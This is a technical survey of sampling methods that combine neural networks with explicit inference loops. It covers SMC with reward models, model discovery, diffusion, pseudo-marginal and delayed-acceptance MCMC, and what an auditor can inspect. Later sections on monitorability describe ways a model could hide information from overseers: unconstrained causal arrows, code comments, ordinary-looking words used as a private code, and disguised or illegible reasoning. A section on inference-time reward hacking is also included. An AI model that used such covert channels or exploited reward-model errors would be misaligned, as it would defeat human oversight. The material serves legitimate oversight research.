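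A set of samples is more useful when the user wants several different solutions, but SMC did poorly at producing them. The chance that at least one of k solutions was correct rose only slightly with k, because most particles had collapsed onto similar text. Replica exchange was less accurate than SMC with one solution but overtook it as k grew.

Repeated resampling causes collapse. If the program draws parents independently, two particles have the same parent with probability 1 divided by the effective sample size. If a run has 15 particles and resamples 15 times, with an effective sample size of 5 each time, any two final solutions have a 96% chance of starting with the same chunk. Even with equal weights, the chance would be 64%. If 14 of the 15 solutions give the same answer, they may agree because they share one lucky opening, not because the answer has a 93% probability.

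Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, studied how many particles accurate sampling requires when a reward model guides the process. Their target is the language model's distribution over correct solutions. They prove that the total variation distance from it is at most

H × √(C(1 + D)/N)

where H is the number of steps and N the number of particles. C limits how much a single step can multiply the chance of eventually being correct. D limits the chi-squared divergence caused by the reward model's errors at any stage. With 20 steps, C = 2 and D = 1, the formula requires 160,000 particles to guarantee an error below 0.1. Far fewer may be enough, but some growth with length is unavoidable. If the reward model is wrong by even a constant factor, every method that never looks ahead needs more particles as solutions get longer.

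Checking the theory required a target that could be sampled directly, so the experiments used the same model's output under a different prompt. With 32 particles and texts of up to 64 tokens, the sampling error rose with the reward model's inaccuracy. In a separate test, the error rose with the difference between the two prompts' distributions. Both results agree with the formula.

High benchmark scores are weak evidence that a sampler represents its target well. Golowich and colleagues ran SMC and best-of-32 on each problem in the MATH500 mathematics benchmark 100 times, and SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority. They then made the reward model's scores more extreme on ten of the problems. This often moved the intermediate targets further from the correct ones but increased accuracy. They suspect that extreme scores eliminate more wrong solutions but also some correct ones. Losing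 some correct solutions does no harm when the user needs only one.

### Theories as particles

In science, a set of weighted theories is often more useful than a single theory, because limited data can fit several. A language model can propose a theory as a program that simulates the data, and the sampler can weight the program by how well its simulations fit the observations. The Explainer network in the Scientist AI design has a similar role.

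Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, call their version ModelSMC. Each particle is a simulator program, which can be hundreds of lines long. In each round, the method works as follows:

1. If the effective sample size is too low, resample the programs.
2. Keep each program unchanged with a fixed probability. Otherwise, ask a language model to revise it, given its recent ancestors and written feedback on how they performed.
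3. Run each new program many times with different parameter values, and use the results to estimate the probability it gives to the real data.
4. Use that probability as the program's weight.

Step 3 needs a density estimator because a simulator produces data without giving their probabilities. Wahl and colleagues use TabPFN, a network already trained on tables of data, which avoids training a new estimator for every program. They then average over the possible parameter values, which penalises programs that fit only at a few finely tuned settings.

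This weight leaves out the program's prior probability and the proposal density, which is the probability that the language model writes the program given that history. Wahl and colleagues define the prior as the distribution of programs that a language model would generate overall, but nobody can calculate a given program's probability under it. Their convergence theorem assumes an idealised sampler with exact likelihoods and proposals drawn from the prior, and the working version meets neither condition.

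Keeping programs unchanged causes another problem, because the sampler reuses the same data every round. If two programs have equal prior probabilities and one has twice the likelihood of the other, their posterior odds are 2 to 1. But if the sampler only copies, weights and resamples them, the odds double each round and reach 32 to 1 in the fifth. New proposals interrupt this process in practice, but the final weights may still be far more concentrated than the posterior.

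Wahl and colleagues report that ModelSMC performed competitively on synthetic tasks. On real neuroscience and pharmacology data, it found programs with interpretable mechanisms, and data simulated from those programs resembled the observations more closely. These results support using ModelSMC to find good programs, but they don't establish that the weights are correct probabilities.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) avoids the need for a proposal density by using the language model only to suggest candidate laws for a pool. The program computes a posterior over that pool alone, and prompts the language model for more candidates when the best law predicts a new experiment badly. A law that the language model suggests ten times should still enter the pool only once, so the language model affects which laws are available but not their weights.

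The posterior is therefore conditional on the pool. Its probabilities add up to 1 even if the pool lacks the true law, much as a sampler's weights can look normal when it has missed a mode. The prediction test offers some protection, since a missing law should eventually lead to bad forecasts.

Murphy's program also chooses the experiments, picking those for which the leading laws' predictions differ most, since the outcomes should best distinguish between the laws. The program builds on SMC-S, a 2024 method by Piriyakulkij and colleagues in which a language model proposes symbolic hypotheses given the current pool, and experiments guide the revisions.

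In the first of three benchmarks, the task is to find the formula that gives the rate of a chemical reaction from seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. There are 57 artificial reactions, and for each one the program starts with 3 measurements and chooses 22 more. It weights each candidate formula by an approximation called the Bayesian information criterion, which takes the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters and divides it by the square root of the number of measurements once for each parameter. With 25 measurements, an extra parameter raises a formula's weight only if it improves the likelihood more than fivefold.

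Murphy compared the method with LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas, and with a language model that predicts outcomes directly from the data. His method needed fewer experiments than either to reach a given accuracy. An error below 0.05 counted as a pass. In one example with 15 measurements, his method's error was 0.033 and LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.750. In another example, where the true rate followed a simple power law, Murphy's program chose a law that levels off at high concentrations and failed with an error of 0.115, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed with 0.018.

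Some of the correct laws in this comparison may have been in Murphy's pool from the start, because the pool begins with nine standard mechanisms and nine of the 57 reactions are standard mechanisms. The averages cover only 115 of the 171 planned runs, because the baseline could not be evaluated at every stage of the other 56.

The second benchmark simulates 30 diabetes patients, each with 13 hidden variables. After two initial recordings, the program chooses four more combinations of meals and insulin doses, then predicts the patient's blood sugar under new combinations. With the same number of experiments, its predictions were again more accurate than those from a language model predicting directly and from two standard methods for fitting time series.

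The third benchmark involves neurons whose ion channels open and close at random. Murphy compared two ways of weighting the candidate models: the Bayesian information criterion and a more careful SMC estimate with 128 particles. Having the right kind of model in the pool mattered more than calculating the weights precisely. Both methods worked well when the models included random fluctuations and much worse when the models were deterministic. In one example, the error was 0.38 for a random model weighted by SMC and 7.41 for a deterministic one weighted by the Bayesian information criterion.

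### Keeping the best program

Evolutionary program search uses a similar loop, but its aim is to find a program with the highest possible score. The best-known examples are FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., 2024) and AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025), which is closed-source. A language model writes variations on earlier programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the better ones become material for the next round. These systems keep a varied population because variety helps the search.

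Neither system has a target distribution, so neither corrects for the proposal density. If a language model proposes one type of program a thousand times more often than another, that type may fill the population, and its share of the population can't be read as a probability. This doesn't matter when the user only wants a program with a high score. For example, if the goal is to find a large mathematical construction, a program that finds a larger one is better, and anyone can check the result by running the program.

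Choosing the highest-scoring explanation of data can mislead. In the fever example, an optimizer would return influenza and omit pneumonia, which has a 32% probability. An optimizer can also pick a less probable theory. Suppose one theory has a likelihood of 1 if its parameter lies in a particular 1% of the range allowed beforehand and zero elsewhere, while another has a likelihood of 0.1 at every setting. An optimizer that tunes the parameter picks the first theory. Averaging over the range gives the theories likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.1, so if they were equally probable beforehand, the second is ten times as probable given the data.

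## Local estimates that contain the whole inference problem

A sampler corrects a network's proposals by comparing them with a target density. If a network also supplies the density, nothing in the sampler corrects errors in it. For example, a network might estimate the target probabilities of the three states, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, but make the first ten times too high. The acceptance test then uses 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, and the chain converges to 53%, 11% and 37%. A better proposal network only makes the chain converge to this wrong distribution faster. The acceptance rate and the effective sample size do not reveal the error, because the program calculates both from the same wrong density.

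Even a small estimate, such as the probability of the next word or the direction in which to remove a little noise, can depend on every possible way of filling in the remaining variables. Using the network only for such estimates may therefore be less safe than it seems.

### Counting solutions to fill in one variable

Suppose we want a random solution of the formula (a or b) and (a or c), with every solution equally likely. If a is true, b and c can take any values, which gives four solutions. If a is false, b and c must both be true, which gives one.

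A program that fills in a, then b, then c must first set a to true with probability 4/5. Computing this probability requires counting all five solutions. With many variables, the count becomes infeasible, as it did for QMR-DT. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero means deciding whether any solution sets a to true, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

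Gibbs sampling needs much less information per step. To redraw a, the program holds b and c fixed and checks the formula twice, once with a set to true and once with a set to false. If b and c are both true, the formula holds either way, so the program tosses a fair coin. Otherwise a must be true. With 50 variables, each redraw still takes two checks. If the program keeps redrawing the variables in turn, it visits the five solutions equally often in the long run, so a is true 4/5 of the time even though the program never calculates that fraction.

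The difficulty now lies in the number of steps. The formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) has two solutions, each with exactly one variable true. Changing either variable alone makes the formula false, so this chain never leaves the solution it starts in. In larger formulas, a chain may need an impractical number of steps to move between groups of solutions.

The program can correct for a bad estimate of the 4/5 if it uses the estimate only as a proposal. Suppose a network sets a to true with probability 1/2, and the program then tosses fair coins for b and c wherever the formula leaves a choice. It produces the solution with a false half the time and each of the other four an eighth of the time. Importance weights of 2 for the first and 8 for the others give all five solutions equal shares. The average weight is 5, the number of solutions.

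### Text written from left to right

An autoregressive model, which generates each token given the ones before it, faces the ordered version of this problem. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) studies a distribution over strings that consist of a formula followed by one of its solutions. A string's unnormalized probability can be computed quickly by checking the solution, but the probability of the next symbol is much harder to compute.

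Given any formula F, we can add a new first variable v and write the formula "v is false or F holds". This formula always has solutions with v false, and it has solutions with v true exactly when F has a solution. A model that gave the correct probability that the first symbol after the new formula is "true" would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, Lin and colleagues prove that no autoregressive network can match this distribution at every length if the network's size and computing time grow only polynomially with the length. Such a network can't even approximate all the next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor. More training doesn't help, because the theorem holds even for the best possible weights.

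Ordinary text may rarely contain such hard cases. Lin and colleagues also multiplied the probabilities of pretrained models by a learned factor that depends on the whole text. This improved predictions on all three collections of ordinary text they tested, but only slightly.

Sometimes a task is hard only because of the order in which the text must be generated. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers texts that consist of a number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can pick two primes and multiply them before writing anything, but a left-to-right model has to write the product first and then factor it. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, the total variation distance between the model's output distribution and the correct one is at least 0.99 once the numbers are long enough.

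Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, point out that a generator free to insert tokens anywhere avoids this problem, because it can write the factors first and then insert the product before them. They also show that a small private memory adds little, since a generator without memory can simulate one with k bits of it by using circuits about 2^k times as large.

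An outer loop can revise tokens in any order, but this doesn't let it factor a given number. It can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but it still has to find the pair.

Rules imposed on a model's output raise the same problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) observes that computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires summing over every text that could come before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 20, that is about 10^89 texts. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, unless P = NP, there are polynomial-time models and rules checkable in polynomial time for which no polynomial-time autoregressive model generates exactly the texts that the original model could generate and the rule allows. The masks described earlier limit computation by checking only one token ahead,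 so they need importance weights.

Lin and colleagues found one way around their theorem. An autoregressive model that writes hidden intermediate text before the answer can represent far more distributions, though hidden text after the answer adds nothing. The drawback for a sampler is that the probability of the answer alone becomes a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. The program can still compute the joint probability of the hidden text and the answer, so an exact sampler has to include both in its state.

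### Guides that look ahead

Sequential Monte Carlo has to select which partial texts to copy before it can evaluate the finished ones. To guide this selection, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to compute a twist function ψ. Their target is the language model's probability for a complete text multiplied by a potential φ, which could, for example, be 1 for texts that pass a test and 0 for the rest. The twist function multiplies the probability of a partial text by a factor that reflects how high φ is likely to be once the text is complete.

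The ideal twist for a partial text is the average of φ over all its continuations, weighted by their probabilities under the language model:

ψ*(beginning) = Σ p(continuation | beginning) × φ(beginning + continuation)

In the counting example, let the base model draw each variable with a fair coin, and let φ be 1 if the formula holds. The ideal twist is 1 after "a is true", since all four continuations work, and 1/4 after "a is false", where only one does. The ratio is 4 to 1, which again gives 4/5. A perfect twist network would have to count the satisfying continuations for every formula it received.

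An imperfect one doesn't change the final target, because its values cancel. With three stages and the base model as the proposal, a particle's weights multiply to

ψ₁ × (ψ₂/ψ₁) × (φ/ψ₂) = φ

Suppose the network gets the twists backwards and gives 1/4 to "a is true" and 1 to "a is false". Of 100 particles, about 50 start with each value, and resampling leaves 20 where a is true and 80 where a is false. The program then draws b and c. All 20 particles where a is true satisfy the formula, each with a final weight of 1 divided by 1/4, or 4. Of the 80 where a is false, 20 satisfy it, each with a weight of 1. The total weights are 80 and 20, which is correct, but the network's mistake leaves only 20 particles to represent four of the five solutions.

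Zhao and colleagues train the twists by minimising, at every length, the KL divergence from the correct distribution over beginnings to the twisted one. This direction heavily penalises missed modes. Training needs samples from the target, and if none are available, the sampler generates approximate ones and weights them with the true φ.

They also help measure the remaining error. SMC's estimate of the log normalizing constant is too low on average. With one exact sample from the target, a modified run gives an estimate that is too high on average, and a small gap between the two estimates shows that the sampler is close to the target. An exact sample is easy to get when the program can simulate a text and its evidence together.

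The learned value cancels only if the program divides it out again. In the method of Puri and colleagues, the process reward model's scores stay in the weights of the finished solutions, so a reward model that overrates a certain kind of step changes the final distribution, whereas a twist network with the same fault would only waste particles.

### Denoising as inference

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, use a network trained to remove Gaussian noise added to examples. Generation starts from pure noise and calls the network many times, removing a little noise each time.

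Write the noisy version as y = αx + βz, where x is a clean example, z is Gaussian noise, and α and β set the proportions. Each step needs the slope of the log density of y, which is called the score (unrelated to a reward model's scores). It equals

(α E[x|y] − βz₀ − αx₀)/β², with y = αx₀ + βz₀

Here x₀ and z₀ are the particular example and noise that produced y, so the numerator is αE[x|y] − y. E[x|y] is the posterior mean, the average of all possible clean examples weighted by their probability given y, so every denoising step solves an inference problem over the whole distribution.

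In the counting example, the first denoising step already requires counting solutions. When y is pure noise it carries no information, so the correct output is the plain average of the five solutions, with true written as 1 and false as −1. That average is 0.2 for each of b and c. For a, which is true in four solutions and false in one, it is 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6.

In *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) proved that the rest of the procedure is efficient. If the average error in the score is at most about ε, the output is within a total variation distance of ε of the target after roughly L²d/ε² steps. Here d is the number of dimensions and L is an upper bound on how quickly the score changes from place to place. With d = 1,000, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The target can have any number of well-separated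 modes.

This is consistent with the earlier result that sampling can take exponentially many evaluations, because that result applies to algorithms that can evaluate only the target's density and slope at chosen points. Chen and colleagues assume that a network has already learned the score, the slope of a noisy version of the target, which combines information from distant modes. They note that some distributions, including certain mixtures of Gaussians, are known to be hard to learn, and that their theorem implies the score is hard to estimate for those too.

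An ordinary diffusion sampler also has no acceptance test, so errors in the denoiser pass into the output. Distillation, which trains a network to do the same job in fewer steps, doesn't add an acceptance test.

A network trained on plentiful examples may learn a good denoiser anyway. In *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023) examined the case where the target is a known formula and the denoiser is as good as any efficient algorithm is believed to be. They studied spin glasses (physical models with random interactions between many variables) and some related problems.

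| Problem | MCMC works | Diffusion works | Autoregressive sampling works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical 3-spin glass | Temperature above 0.61 | Above 0.67 | Above 0.71 |
| Ising 3-spin glass | Temperature above 0.68 | Above 0.74 | Above 0.76 |
| Two-colouring a random hypergraph | Up to 9.5 constraints per variable | Up to 8.4 | Up to 8.4 |

The third problem closely resembles the counting example because each constraint forbids a group of variables from all having the same colour. When there are between 8.4 and 9.5 constraints per variable, simple local moves sample the solutions efficiently, while the other two methods need estimates that are believed to be impossible to compute efficiently.

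At intermediate noise levels, two very different answers to the denoising problem become stable, and the best known algorithm converges to the wrong one. A diffusion sampler has to pass through these noise levels, but a Markov chain on the original variables doesn't.

Ghio and colleagues also found that diffusion and autoregressive methods tolerate more noise than MCMC is predicted to when the task is to recover a sparse hidden pattern from a noisy matrix, so neither approach is better in general. These thresholds apply to random problems in the limit of infinitely many variables, and the claim that no efficient denoiser exists is widely believed but unproven.

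### Longer runs against a learned reward

A program that selects answers by their reward-model scores will favour the answers that the model overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model rates above every sensible answer. Best-of-10 returns nonsense about 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63%, and best-of-10,000 almost always. Drawing more samples also improves the choice among sensible answers, so true quality can rise at first and then fall.

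A sampler exploits the same error only up to a limit. If the target multiplies the probability of nonsense by 100 and leaves other answers unchanged, nonsense makes up 9% of the target. A short chain that starts from the language model's usual output will produce less nonsense than this, and a longer chain will approach 9% but not exceed it. Making the target depend more strongly on the reward raises this limit, to 91% if the multiplier is 10,000.

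*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which best-of-N reduced true performance once N passed a critical value. It applies the same reasoning to beam search, which takes a maximum at every step. Even errors with no pattern inflate the winning score. If 1,000 equally good answers get scores with independent normal errors, the highest score is on average 3.2 standard deviations too high. If the errors are larger for some kinds of answer, those kinds win too often.

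*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. It proposes hedging, which means tuning how strongly the program selects so that it stops near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes best-of-N more pessimistic about the rewards, without retraining the reward model.

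How much this matters at ordinary values of N is less clear. Best-of-N moves away from the language model's distribution slowly, because each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. *From Curiosity to Caution* suggests that this slow drift explains why one earlier remedy hardly improved on plain best-of-N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by how often an answer wins a pairwise comparison, which is closer to how developers train reward models. It proves that properly tuned best-of-N is optimal by that measure under minimal conditions. The tuning is essential and requires some information about true quality beyond the reward model's output.

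### Random estimates that preserve the target

MCMC can still converge to the exact target when the program can't calculate the density p(x), as long as it can draw a random estimate of p(x) that is never negative and is correct on average. Pseudo-marginal MCMC uses these estimates directly in the acceptance test. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) calls this convergence surprising.

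The proof treats the state and its estimate as a pair. Write the estimate as p(x)w, where w is a random factor with mean 1 and density m(w|x). Give the pair (x, w) the target density p(x) w m(w|x). Averaging over w leaves p(x), because w has mean 1. Now apply the usual acceptance test to the pair, drawing x' from the network and w' from m:

p(x') w' m(w'|x') q(x|x') m(w|x) / (p(x) w m(w|x) q(x'|x) m(w'|x'))

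The m terms cancel, leaving the ordinary ratio with estimates in place of exact densities. The program never needs w or m separately.

The proof requires the program to store the estimate for the current state and reuse it until the chain moves, as *Pseudo-Marginal Slice Sampling* (2015) stresses. Suppose states A and B are equally probable and the program always proposes moving to the other state. The estimate for A is always 1, while the estimate for B is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The chain moves from A to B only when the estimate for B is 2, so it leaves A with probability 1/2. The stored estimate at B is then 2, so the chain also leaves B with probability 1/2 and spends half its time in each state. If the program redrew the estimate at every step, the estimate for B would be 0 half the time, and the chain would then be certain to move back to A. It would leave B with probability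 3/4 overall and spend only 40% of its time there.

Storing the estimate can also make the chain stick. If an estimate is 100 times too high, the chain may stay in that state for around 100 proposals. Averaging more draws makes the estimates less variable, but each estimate then takes longer to compute.

This repair usually doesn't work for a neural network's error, because the network gives the same wrong value for the same input every time, so averaging repeated calls doesn't help. The repair needs random estimates that are proven to be unbiased, such as SMC's estimate of a normalizing constant. The network can supply the proposals or twists inside the sampler that produces these estimates, where its errors affect only their variability. *Marginal sequential Monte Carlo for doubly intractable models* (2017) notes that unbiased estimates also give valid importance weights, so the repair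 isn't limited to Markov chains.

An unbiased estimate of the log density isn't enough either, because exponentiating it gives a biased estimate of the density. If the errors in the log density are normal with standard deviation 1, the density estimate averages e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the true density. This factor would cancel if the errors were equally large everywhere, but they usually aren't. Jacob and Thiery (2013), in *On nonnegative unbiased estimators*, prove that no general algorithm can turn unbiased estimates of a number into nonnegative unbiased estimates of a non-constant function of that number. Any solution has to use extra information about the particular problem.

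### A cheap network before an exact test

In many engineering problems the exact density can be computed, but only slowly, because each evaluation requires a physical simulation. The simplest shortcut is to replace the simulation with a network in the acceptance test. *Warped Gradient-Enhanced Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Exponential Family Likelihoods* (2021) contrasts this inexact method with delayed acceptance, which Christen and Fox introduced in 2005 and which preserves the exact target.

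Let s(x) be the network's cheap estimate of the density. The program first runs an ordinary acceptance test with s in place of p. If the proposal fails, the chain stays where it is and the program skips the simulation. If it passes, the program calculates p(x') and accepts with probability

min(1, p(x') s(x) / (p(x) s(x')))

This follows from the earlier derivation. Let Q(x'|x) be the probability that the program proposes x' and x' passes the first test. That test satisfies detailed balance for s, so Q(x|x')/Q(x'|x) = s(x)/s(x'). Using Q as the proposal in the usual formula gives the second test. If the network overrates a proposed state tenfold relative to the current one, the second test is at most a tenth as likely to accept it as it would be if both estimates were right.

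If a simulation takes 10 minutes, testing 1,000 proposals exactly takes about a week. If the network rejects 950 of them first, testing the remaining 50 takes just over eight hours. A less accurate network saves less time, because more of the proposals it accepts fail the exact second test, after the program has already run the simulation. *Neural network surrogates with uncertainty quantification for inverse problems* (2026) uses the acceptance rate of the second test to check the network, and shows that this rate approaches 1 as the network's error approaches 0.

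A high acceptance rate is reassuring only about the states the chain has reached. If the network badly underestimates the probability of a distant mode, the chain can still miss that mode, because the first test rejects almost every proposal that would reveal the mistake.

As with learned proposals, the network must stay fixed while the program collects samples. *Delayed acceptance sampling with Hamiltonian proposal subchains for random field materials inference* (2026) trains its network only during an initial period and discards the samples from that period. The answer is also only as accurate as the simulation. In *Deep surrogate accelerated delayed-acceptance HMC for Bayesian inference of spatio-temporal heat fluxes* (2022), the second test uses a finite-difference solver, which itself approximates the heat equation on a grid.

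Neither repair works for a reward model that stands in for human judgement, because its errors don't average out and there is no exact density to use in a second test. Some tasks have a slow check that users trust, such as running a program's full set of tests. For those tasks, the reward model can screen proposals, and the check can determine which ones to accept.

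## What an observer can inspect

An explicit loop keeps its state outside the network, so the program can write every step to a file. Someone who did not build the system can then check the run without understanding the network. How much they can learn from the file depends on what the state represents and how much of the computation happens inside each network call.

### The record of a run

A useful log contains enough to repeat every decision.

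| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Current state and proposal | List the candidates the sampler considered, including those it rejected |
| Target density of each | Recalculate it from the formula |
| Proposal density in both directions | Repeat the acceptance test, and see which moves the network favours |
| Random seed | Replay the run |
| Network version | Confirm that the weights stayed fixed, or try another network |

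Suppose the fever sampler is at "influenza only", with a target density of 0.01584, and the network proposes "pneumonia only", with a density of 0.00784. The log records a proposal probability of 0.6 for this move and 0.9 for its reverse. The acceptance probability is then (0.00784 × 0.9)/(0.01584 × 0.6), or 0.74. The program draws the random number 0.61 and accepts the move. A faulty program that left out the proposal probabilities would calculate an acceptance probability of 0.49 and reject the move, so an observer can distinguish the two programs from this one line of the log.

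Network arithmetic can differ slightly between types of hardware, so a replay from the seed may drift away from the original run. If the log stores the proposals and their densities, an auditor can check the acceptance decisions without running the network. The auditor can also reweight the stored states to reflect a different assumption. For example, if a doctor thinks pneumonia is twice as common as the model assumes, the auditor can give each state with pneumonia about twice the weight.

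Auditors can also rerun the sampler with a different proposal network. A correct sampler should still converge to the same posterior, so if the answers differ, at least one run was too short or at least one network cannot reach some of the states. Two one-pass networks can also disagree, but auditors then have no target density for judging which answer is more accurate.

Raising the step limit is a similar test. In the three-state example, an auditor who repeatedly doubled the limit and averaged over many chains would see the answer settle. But a chain stuck in one mode also looks settled, so the auditor should start chains in different places. If a random start has a 10% chance of landing in a second mode, ten starts will all miss it about 35% of the time.

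These tests explain why the program accepted pneumonia. They do not explain why the network proposed it.

### A recurrent network with a readable state

The loop and the network together form a recurrent computation. Let s_t be the sampler's state after t steps, e the evidence and u_t the random numbers for the next step. Then

s_(t+1) = F(s_t, e, u_t)

where F includes both the network call and the acceptance test. A recurrent network follows the same equation with a hidden vector as its state, usually without the random numbers. The explicit loop still carries memory from step to step, but in variables that a programmer chose.

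| What passes between steps | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| 100 yes-or-no variables | 100 bits |
| A graph of causes over 20 variables, with 380 possible arrows | 380 bits |
| 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 | 16,000 bits |
| A hidden vector of 5,000 sixteen-bit numbers | 80,000 bits |
| A program of 300 lines, with 40 seven-bit characters in each | 84,000 bits |
| 1,000 particles with 100 yes-or-no variables each | 100,000 bits |

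These are upper limits, and a hidden vector probably uses much less than its limit because small differences between numbers get lost. A single diagnosis has far less room for unexplained memory than a hidden vector. A long program or a large population of particles can hold as much as the vector, so small capacity cannot explain why they are readable.

The number of steps hidden from view also matters. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it by describing a network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums. The opaque serial depth is the longest chain of such operations between one readable point and the next, using the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same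 function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the paper gives upper bounds. If every written token counts as readable, the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models run from 4,490 for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

Suppose a sampler makes about 2,000 calls to a network with a depth of 4,490. The opaque depth stays near 4,490 if the sampler's state is readable, but it can reach about 9 million if each call passes a hidden vector to the next.

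### When the record is informative

The log describes the computation well only if nothing else carries information between calls, a human reader can interpret the state, and each call does little computation.

Information can carry over between calls without appearing in the log. A network that keeps training during the run stores information in its weights, which is another reason to freeze them. A language model may keep cached activations from earlier calls. ModelSMC, which samples scientific theories as programs, shows its language model recent ancestors of each program and written feedback on them, so a complete log would need to include both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat depth as unbounded when a model has a lasting memory that nobody can read, because the contents could have come from a computation of any length. The Predictor in the Scientist AI design is meant to avoid this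 by being stateless.

Familiar symbols may not have their usual meanings. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count tokens as readable only if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-understandable material, and developers have neither added new kinds of output nor trained the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. These conditions exclude a model that encodes its activations as ordinary-looking words and decodes them at the next step. The paper also excludes tokens through which training has passed gradients from later layers, because this can gradually turn the tokens into a private code. An ordinary acceptance test blocks such gradients, but a developer who replaced it with a smooth approximation during training would let them through.

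The computation inside a call to the network is harder to limit. A language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it proposes a program, and a log that keeps only the program leaves out most of the computation. Studies of look-ahead in chess networks suggest that even a single forward pass may contain some search.

A causal graph meets these conditions well. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer represents one claim, which an auditor can check against the data. The weakness is that the data barely constrain some arrows. Adding or removing one of these barely changes the target density, so a network could in principle use 50 of them to pass 50 bits of information to a later call. The loop can erase this information by redrawing those arrows with Gibbs sampling between calls, which leaves the target distribution unchanged.

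A program also has an exact meaning, because anyone can run it. But comments, variable names and unused functions can carry information to the next revision without affecting the output. The loop can delete comments and rename variables before passing the program on, but it can't reliably find all the code that runs without changing the output. An auditor would also need a long time to read hundreds of lines for every candidate.

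Free text is the least dependable state, because readable text need not reveal the reasoning behind it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) leaves open whether models can disguise their written reasoning on purpose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow the text and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The leading models of the time did well on both, but the test was not designed for models that deliberately mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that tokens can meet their definition and still become illegible after reinforcement learning. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026)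 reports that written reasoning is already becoming less interpretable, and predicts that models will give each word more meanings than it has in ordinary English.

### Language models that loop internally

Recurrent-depth models repeat some of their layers before producing each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers convert the text into an internal representation e, four form a block R that runs repeatedly, and two convert the result into probabilities for the next token. The block starts from a random state s_0 and computes s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)). The state for each token holds 5,280 sixteen-bit numbers, or 84,480 bits.

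The number of repetitions varied randomly during training, averaging about 32, so a user can choose how many to run. The table shows accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Repetitions | Layers run per token | SciQ | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 84.8% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 36 | 91.5% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.6% | 34.4% |
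| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 38.2% |

Accuracy on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, stops improving early, while accuracy on the harder ARC questions keeps rising with more repetitions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from zero with one repetition to between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the answers were scored.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the recurrent model solved about five times as many GSM8K problems as this version but ran 16.5 times as many layers per token. Training the full model took roughly as much computation per token as training a conventional model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, a conventional model with 7 billion parameters, scored 62–66% on GSM8K after training on five times as much text. By this estimate, the two training runs needed similar amounts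 of computation. Geiping and colleagues had enough computing power for only one full run, on a largely untested mixture of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recurrence.

The clearer advantage is memory. A model with 3.5 billion stored parameters can use as much computation per token as a conventional 50-billion-parameter model. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that repeating layers also doesn't lengthen the context, whereas each step of written reasoning does.

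An observer can repeat some of a sampler's tests on such a model. Geiping and colleagues designed their model to settle into the same state from different random starts, and it can stop when the output probabilities barely change between repetitions. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56. But an observer has no target density to compare the settled state with, so a stable answer may still be wrong. Recurrence can also fail during training. In one abandoned run, the model learned to ignore its incoming state and performed no better with 32 repetitions than with one.

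Other designs carry hidden states from one token to the next. Coconut (2024) feeds the network's final hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this greatly increases the opaque depth unless someone can interpret the vectors. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) passes its top-layer state to the next token without running extra layers. Unlike earlier designs of this kind, it can be trained on all positions in a text in parallel rather than one token at a time. Sheffield and colleagues consider scaled-up versions especially concerning, because hidden reasoning could continue through the whole context.

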